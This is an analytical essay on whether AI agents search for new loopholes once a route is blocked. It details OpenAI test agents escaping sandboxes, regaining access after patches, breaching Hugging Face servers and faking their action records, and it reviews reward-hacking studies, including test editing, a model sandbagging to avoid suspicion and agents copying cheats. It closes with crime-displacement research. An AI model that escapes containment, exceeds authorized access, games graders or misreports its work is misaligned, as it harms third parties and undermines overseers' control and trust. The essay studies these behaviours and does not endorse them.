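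The disagreement comes partly from the tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, none cheated on more than 2 percent. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four when it could open the planted folder and the least on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rank on one kind of cheating is a poor guide to its rank on another.

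## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. A few days earlier, OpenAI had closed a route that agents had been using to reach the internet, so the incident is an unplanned test of what capable agents do after a route is closed. It has no comparison group, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

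The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, both published on August 26. OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings, which mostly cover July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could redact their report, and they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis because most of the transcripts were extremely long.

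### How agents first got out

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, and OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to work alone. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

The first episodes that OpenAI describes in detail came from ordinary training tasks. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board.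 By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly with what they had learned from the board. A month later, they gained administrator control of the service.

An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

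### What happened after OpenAI closed the route

The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. Over the next two days, OpenAI blocked the known route to administrator control, removed the credentials that agents had shared, restricted the requests they could make and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. Three early attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

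Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the service. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which used a different feature of the service.

| What agents gained | First gained | OpenAI's fixes | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message board | May 12 | July 5–6 | July 8 |
| Internet access through the service | May 26 | July 5–6 | July 8 |
| Administrator control of the service | June 26 | July 5–6 | July 13 |

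About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and by July 13 they had taken private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out that day and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20.

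This is better evidence of switching than most of the cases in the older collections, because the block has a date, agents tried to get past it and failed, and OpenAI attributes the later escape to a separate flaw that nobody had known about. The new routes also ran through the same service as the old ones, a resemblance that Yudkowsky's argument predicts. OpenAI had fixed particular weaknesses, but agents could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet, which made it worth attacking. On July 20, OpenAI blocked agents' access to the service, and later removed it from the research environment. OpenAI also stopped the evaluation and shut down the models over the following days, so nobody knows whether the broader fix would have held against them.

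Agents took longer to regain administrator control. They tried and failed on July 9, then succeeded four days later through another flaw. The patch therefore delayed them by about a week, but the delay didn't help OpenAI because nobody was watching.

It is less clear that the block caused the agents to switch. The agents of July 8 were new runs with no memory of the earlier ones, and the old messages were gone. But OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced improvised communication and the probing of infrastructure, so the agents may have started with a habit of exploring whatever services they could reach. In that case, the habit would have come from search during training, and the agents would have found the new flaw through search at run time. A block more clearly caused a switch on July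 9, when an agent tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls, and got around them through the package service, all within a single run.

### Impossible tasks and very long runs

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a reported software vulnerability into a working attack. According to Willison (2026), its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in popular software. An agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The instructions required the agent to use one specified vulnerability.

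No model OpenAI had tested had ever produced a correct answer to any of 198 tasks in the benchmark. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve with the specified vulnerability.

An agent that works honestly on an impossible task scores nothing, so almost any cheat scores higher. The agents also had a lot of time to look for cheats, and OpenAI let some of them use far more reasoning than its products allow. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI reports that agents "rarely 'gave up'" and that some pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning.

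Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined in, and only 1,200 were on the message board. Many of the rest may have had solvable tasks or never found the board. But one discovery was enough, because the agent that made it could tell the others on the board. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would find it is about 86 percent. When one agent showed on July 11 that it could read private files on a Hugging Face server, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack.

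The incident doesn't show whether the agents would eventually have stopped on their own. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of them ended at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably terminated them. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, one posted on the board that its line of attack no longer worked, and others decided to wait. Meanwhile, some agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they continued until OpenAI began ending the runs on July 19.

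The incident was not a fair test of the claim, even though the agents' search looks like one that only an outside limit can stop. OpenAI describes the tasks as difficult and "without a safe exit". An agent that had concluded its task was impossible would not have been rewarded for saying so. OpenAI says it is now training models to report broken tasks or stop safely.

### What the agents were after

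OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had found a general way to work out the flag for any task without solving the task, and they could have submitted that flag and passed.

They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked.

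Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't check the classifications in detail and say the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, and neither describes agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face.

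The check they expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents were in effect working around an imagined patch, which made the simple cheat look worthless, so they moved on to a much more harmful one. Deterrence may therefore backfire when an agent has no honest way to succeed, because telling it that cheats will fail may only make it look for a cheat that the checks can't detect.

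The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack an elaborate cover-up, which is accurate if it means a cover-up aimed at a scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people, although they warn that their AI analysts could have missed it.

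The agents did not always act like systems maximizing their own scores. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help the others. A pure score maximizer would have left those risks to other agents. Other agents had pressured a few of the volunteers, telling them they had nothing left to lose. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and many agents wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective".

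### Refusals, and the effect of a different setup

Some agents objected. One that saw what was happening on the board called it "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't". Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

These limits had only a weak effect. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorized, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

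OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and hasn't published the underlying rates or the number of runs. Still, a drop that large suggests that much of the behaviour depended on the agents' instructions and setting rather than on a fixed drive to get past every obstacle.

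A hundredfold drop doesn't guarantee safety, because companies run so many agents. In the example of 20,000 agents, the drop would cut the chance that any of them finds a way out from 86 percent to 2 percent, but running a hundred times as many agents would raise it back to 86 percent.

### How far the case generalizes

The July breach happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses for customers, including the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly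 available model, without its usual safeguards.

The agents' assignment was to exploit software, so they were using hacking skills from the start, and one more break-in may have seemed like a small step. The assignment also led agents to the package service, since an agent attacking a program will often want to download other versions of it. But agents could distinguish the program they had permission to attack from another company's servers, and one wrote that the user had authorized an attack only on the program. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it set the limits.

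The behaviour began on tasks other than hacking. The agents that first tried to get out and first left notes were working on a spreadsheet and a protein database. On May 13, another agent looking for the same database used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face. In a different training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of its own machine, changed the time there, and received a positive reward.

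OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The habit of working around a missing tool therefore seems general, and other developers could teach it too if they reward agents on tasks that don't work as intended. It is harder to extrapolate from the scale of the July attack, because neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues tested whether the same model, given an impossible spreadsheet and an equally large budget, would have broken into another company's servers.

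## How persistent the model's search is, and what drives it

A language model doesn't get bored or sleepy, which is one reason to expect its search to outlast a person's. But developers cap the number of turns, the amount of text or the cost of every run, and the run ends when it reaches the cap. Many runs end sooner because the model decides it has finished or nothing else is worth trying.

How long a model keeps trying depends largely on its training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that reinforcement learning teaches models to persist, and to try things that probably won't work when they have no better idea, because both habits help with many kinds of tasks. This is a hypothesis that the post doesn't measure. If it is right, developers could also train models to stop earlier by rewarding them for stopping at the right moment.

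The cap on a single run can be misleading, too. If each agent stops after 50 turns but a developer starts a thousand agents, the search as a whole gets 50,000 turns. The length of the search then depends on how much computing the developer will pay for.

### Tasks with no honest solution

An agent's persistence is easiest to see when honest work can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions could call for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Any program that passes the altered tests must violate the instructions. The researchers told agents to prioritize the instructions over the tests, to leave the tests alone, and to stop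 and explain if they found a faulty test.

Many agents cheated anyway. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when one test expected a wrong value, and 54 percent when the tests also contradicted each other. On 103 shorter programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or that counted its own runs so it could give two different answers to the same question. In one case, GPT-5 satisfied two contradictory tests at once by creating an object that was equal to any text.

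In the standard set-up, an agent had no way to end the run by reporting the problem. The instructions told it to stop, but the software required a fixed number of turns, listed the failed tests after each submission and allowed up to ten submissions. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run at once by submitting a request for human help. They also compared their strict instructions with looser ones that said little more than to follow the specification and not modify the tests. The table shows the results on tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

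| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before (%) | Cheating after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option to stop and ask for help | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop and ask for help | Software projects | o3 | 49 | 12 |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
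| Strict instead of loose instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85 | 33 |

The two OpenAI models stopped most of their cheating on software projects when they were offered a safe exit. They ended their own runs before they ran out of turns, which is the best evidence against the claim that only an outside limit stops a blocked agent. But the offer also reminded them that the task might be faulty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the exit from that of the reminder. The offer had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so an exit isn't enough for some models.

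Allowing agents up to ten submissions instead of one, so that they could fail and try again, raised cheating only from 33 to 38 percent, averaged over all the models. That is a smaller increase than expected if agents kept searching for as long as they were allowed to. But agents with only one submission could still run the tests themselves in earlier turns, so they already had many chances to try things out.

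The researchers also blocked one way of cheating by making the tests read-only. Claude models did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing the tests, and the block worked especially well against Opus 4.1, which evidently did not switch to another kind of cheat in most of the cases where it would have edited them. The block did not prevent special-casing or the false-equality trick, which OpenAI's models used more often, so those models could still cheat in ways they already used.

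Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard ones, whereas Thaman found that cheating increased when honest work became harder. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. An honest agent scores zero on these impossible versions however hard the original task was, so a harder task only makes cheating more difficult. Some agents may have been willing to cheat but lacked the turns or ability to do it.

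Their runs were short, with at most 50 turns on the software projects. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B on the benchmark's impossible programming problems, some of which lasted 120 turns. The model cheated successfully in 42 runs. The other 61 include both failed cheats and refusals, so they don't show how often the model gave up. But it did sometimes decline to cheat, and Meek and colleagues labelled passages in which it accepted that the tests would fail or rejected a workaround.

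The researchers compared the model's internal activity in those passages with its activity when it decided to cheat. The two patterns overlapped substantially, and both usually appeared shortly before the model acted. One hypothesis they consider is that the overlap reflects pressure to finish the task. That would fit the effect of the exit in the earlier experiment. An agent can relieve this pressure by cheating or by reporting the fault, but reporting works only if it ends the run.

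### Telling a model not to cheat

A June 2025 test by METR is often cited as proof that instructions don't work. In the test, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR gave o3 a task about speeding up a program and added a different sentence or two to each version of the instructions. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reprints the results.

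| Added to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Do not cheat | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Do not reward hack | 70% (14 of 20) |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% (14 of 20) |

With 20 runs, a measured rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent, so the table can't show that one instruction worked better than another, or that asking for the intended method backfired. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

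METR counted plans in the model's first response, before any honest attempt or any cheat had failed. The results therefore show that the model was strongly inclined to cheat on this task from the start, but they don't show how long it would have kept trying.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. It cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on a broad set of METR's software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. In the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. The research tasks may also have been harder.

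Zhong and colleagues got much better results from instructions than METR did, even with the same model. Their instructions told the agent what to do when the tests were wrong, whereas METR's mostly told it what not to do. Telling an agent not to cheat doesn't help it when it has to produce a fast program and sees no honest way to make it fast enough. The difference in instructions is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks also differed in other ways. But together the two studies suggest that giving the agent a safe alternative matters more than prohibiting cheating.

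### Steady search or erratic effort

A long search may still be a poor one if the model wanders from idea to idea. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a coding agent should pass a test, and a failure counts as an error of 1. If it fails in all 30 runs, the average error is 1, all from bias. If it fails in half the runs, the average error is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is zero in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

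The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each question in half by length, the longer answers were still more erratic, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

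Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the erratic share for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because a model with more room to reason can catch its own mistakes. Although models are more erratic when they happen to reason for longer, giving them a larger budget doesn't necessarily make them more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would reduce the risk from nearest unblocked strategies, because an agent that loses track of what it is doing is less likely to keep looking for new routes each time one is blocked.

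However, their measure compares separate runs and reveals little about how steadily a model works within one. An agent might cheat in 3 runs out of 30 and work methodically for hours in each of those three. If a cheat counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so by this measure the misbehaviour is 90 percent erratic, even though each episode was a careful search. Scattered behaviour may even be worse for a developer who runs thousands of agents, because agents that try different things will find more of the open routes than agents that all try the same thing.

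Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where the score matched what people wanted. They worry that where developers have specified the objective badly, the resulting systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is about those cases. When o3 could see a scoring program that was easy to fool, it planned to cheat fairly consistently, in at least 14 of every 20 runs.

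### No ill will is needed, but there may still be limits

There is now plenty of evidence that models cheat without intending harm. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" each time. The model could identify the plan as contrary to the user's wishes, but the plan was to return a stored answer instead of writing a fast program, and nothing in the example suggests an aim to hurt anyone.

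Such a system may still have limits, just as a burglar with no grudge against a household may still refuse to hurt the people in it. To find a model's limits, researchers would have to offer it a harmful route that it understands, can use and expects to score well, and then see whether it declines. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* lists as an open question whether there are cheats that models never use even when they are capable enough to understand them. The closest evidence so far comes from the July 2026 attack, in which a few agents objected but most of those already active on the message board joined in.

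In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the picture of a model that will do anything for reward. He argued that people misunderstand what reward does in training, which is to strengthen whatever processes in the model led to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. It might develop a habit of picking up rubbish, a preference for tidy rooms or a desire for reward itself. All three earn reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the robot acquires.

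Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) applies this to the search for loopholes. An agent built to find whatever plan an evaluator rates most highly is working against the evaluator, because in a large enough space of plans, some of the top-rated ones will fool the evaluator. Yudkowsky's happiness machine is an agent of this kind. Turner thought this was a design fault that developers could avoid. An agent that cares about tidy rooms has no reason to look for a plan that merely makes it believe the rooms are tidy.

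Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected in 2023 to the comparison with computer security. Security engineers must assume that somebody is looking for flaws, because attackers exist no matter how well the engineers work. A trained model will look for flaws in its own objective only if something in its training has made it do so. On this view, developers who treat every model as an attacker are preparing for a problem they may not have.

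One reply is that the objection applies only to search at run time. Training is also a search, and it favours high-scoring behaviour whatever the model's goals are. If a model happens to find an exploit and is rewarded for it, training strengthens whatever produced the exploit, as Turner's account of reward predicts. The organisms in Ofria's experiments had no goals, and two of his patches still failed.

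The other reply is that training will often produce models that do care about reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that working out which outputs the automated grader will score highly is a good strategy under almost any reward. A robot that cares about tidy rooms gets less reward whenever the grader's standard of tidiness differs from its own, while a robot that cares about the grader's score never has this problem. The second robot's advantage grows as training becomes more varied.

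### Whether models follow the grader or the user

These positions are hard to test by observation, because when the grader rewards helping the user, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help the user. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two goals by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers did not put these claims in the instructions because a capable model might have recognized a test and changed its behavior.

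Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each rate comes from about 300 runs of the test.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion (%) | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty (%) |
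|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

Beliefs about the grader shifted the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. In a second test, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports, the late version was again much more sensitive to these beliefs than the early one. The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference, while its choices between users' and leadership's preferences barely changed.

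The early version was relatively insensitive to the grader, which supports Turner's warning against assuming that reward becomes the goal. But OpenAI's training made the model much more sensitive to the grader, apparently without anyone intending it, so his hope that developers can avoid producing such models looks harder to fulfil.

The 9 percent figure matters as much as the 87 percent figure. When the late version believed that the grader valued honesty, it usually kept its promise and let the task fail. It showed no particular preference for breaking promises or even for finishing the task. This is bad for anyone who wants a model to be honest on principle, but it also means that the model will stop when it believes the grader rewards stopping.

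The experiment only partly tests the security comparison. It measured whether the model did what the grader was known to reward, whereas an attacker looks for mistakes that nobody has pointed out. Some other evidence in the paper is closer to what an attacker does. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Pope is right that a model need not behave like an attacker, but some models do, and the security comparison is fair for those.

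All the evidence about change during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have altered the models in unintended ways. Pre-release versions without safety training are a poor guide to the models companies sell. Still, the method gave sensible results on models deliberately trained to please a known party, with the partial exception of one trained to please users.

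Højmark and colleagues used the same method on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, with very different results. On one style preference, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Both models had learned to cheat by editing tests. A model can apparently learn a particular cheat without coming to favour the grader much, which is close to what Turner described.

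### Copying a cheat that failed

Another possible driver is seeing other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents in all. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

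Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The pursuit of a high score doesn't easily explain this, since it would give them little reason to repeat something that had just failed. The agents seem to have treated the cheat as a sign of how people work in that setting, or simply as an idea they would not otherwise have had.

Such imitation makes the search less efficient than the theory assumes, but no safer. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An agent that would have behaved well alone can therefore join a search that another agent started, as many did in July. If a developer catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it, blocking it may draw their attention to the route.

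### How much models differ

The most capable models do not cheat the most in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests launched in December 2026. This suggests that a strong search is not enough to produce cheating. The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

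At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). It also reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Cheating in this test includes more than fooling a scorer. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

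The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates of the three Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight. All of these models can search for ways to finish a task, but some of the best rarely cheat, so how a model uses that ability must depend heavily on how its developers trained it.

A low published cheating rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show what an agent does after someone closes a route it was using, or when a task has no honest solution. Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks occasionally cheated on harder versions.

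## What human attackers do when a route is closed

The claim that a model's search is worse than a human attacker's depends on the evidence about attackers. Wiener's Manichaean devil, an opponent who changes tactics as soon as a defender understands them, is an idealization. Criminologists have spent decades studying whether real crime moves when someone closes off an opportunity.

### How often crime moves

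Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, lists five things an offender can change: the time, place, target, method and type of crime. But crime sometimes also falls in places or at times that a prevention measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or less rewarding instead of trying to change offenders. Many evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, so the review covers 572 checks. The table shows the breakdown of those checks from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

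| What could change | Checks | Displacement (%) | Wider benefit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23 | 37 |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26 | 16 |
| Target | 80 | 33 | 24 |
| Method | 49 | 22 | 12 |
| Time | 31 | 36 | 16 |
| All | 572 | 26 | 27 |

Displacement appeared in about a quarter of the checks, and so did the opposite effect, a wider benefit. The two rates are equal only because of the results for place. In every other row, displacement was more common. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is mostly about changes of target and method, and for those two together, displacement appeared in 29 percent of checks and a wider benefit in 19 percent. The usual summary, that benefits spread about as often as crime moves, is therefore too optimistic for this purpose, although about 70 percent of those checks found no displacement.

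When crime did move to a nearby area, it usually cancelled only part of the gain, judging by the 13 evaluations with enough data to tell. All these figures are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and many evaluations had designs too weak to show whether crime had moved. Evaluations can also miss offenders who move to another city or switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as online fraud.

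Later reviews mostly agree. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 studies of policing aimed at particular places and found that crime was at least as likely to fall in nearby areas as to move there. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), which covers larger areas, found no significant overall effect on nearby crime.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports quite different figures in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*. Some form of displacement appeared in 38 of 69 studies, or 55 percent, and a wider benefit in 30 of 33. Different counting methods probably explain much of the gap. CREST counted a study as showing displacement if it found any sign of it. If a study checked for four kinds of displacement and found one, CREST would count the whole study as positive, whereas Guerette and Bowers would record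 one positive result out of four.

Only three of CREST's studies reported a change of method, two about burglars and one about pirates. The example closest to Yudkowsky's story comes from the port of Rotterdam. The port tightened its security against outsiders, which did little to stop employees who already had passes. Some of them then began helping cocaine traffickers by getting round the checks or handing over information and access cards.

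### Why many offenders give up

Committing a different crime takes effort and carries risk, and the gain may not be worth it. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Crime at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles fell after security improved in the early 1990s, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports no sign that the robbers turned to banks or to other kinds of robbery. In London, after the authorities closed streets and police cracked down on a street prostitution market, many of the women left the trade altogether because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

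When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, only 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

Career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs are more likely to carry on offending after a route is closed. They tend to choose similar targets and methods, close to where they offended before. The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts that an optimizer will also pick a similar option, because that option shares whatever made the first one score well. Offenders have the further reason that a similar crime requires no new skills and no knowledge of an unfamiliar neighbourhood. A language model can already use many tools and techniques, so it has less reason to stay close to the blocked route.

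### Hackers who return to a half-fixed flaw

Professional hackers are probably harder to discourage than shoplifters. Zero-days are software flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2022), a member of Google's Project Zero security team, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four were variants of zero-days from 2021.

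In some cases the vendor had blocked the known exploit's path but left the underlying flaw in place, so attackers reached it by another path. One fix for the iPhone's software checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, thought the finding fitted what the team knew about attackers, who "take the path of least resistance".

Of the 41 zero-days found to have been exploited in 2022, 17 (41 percent) were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities, up from 25 percent in 2020, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). The rise could mean that attackers were exploiting more variants, or that defenders had become better at recognizing them.

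These figures give the share of new exploits that resembled old ones, not the share of patches that attackers got around. Google detected 69 zero-days in 2021, and attackers were caught exploiting variants of seven of them in 2022, which gives a rough estimate of 10 percent for the second share. The true share is probably higher, because nobody detects every attack and some variants appear years later, but it could be well below half. Two of the 17 variants existed only because a later software change had undone an old fix, so they don't show that anyone searched for a way around a patch.

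Even in a closely studied case, it can be hard to tell a variant from the original. In July 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing files within organizations, and Microsoft identified ways to bypass its patches for two flaws. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, corrected its alert, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), to say that attackers had exploited the two original flaws and not the bypasses. It had already added one of the bypasses to its catalogue of exploited flaws.

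Newer reviews sort zero-days by product instead of by their resemblance to older flaws, but they include a case where a vendor closed a whole class of flaws at once. About half of Chrome's known exploitable bugs had involved one kind of memory error, and in 2022 Google announced a general defence against it. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that none of the eight Chrome zero-days of 2023 used that kind of error. Attackers turned to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript and to components that several browsers share.

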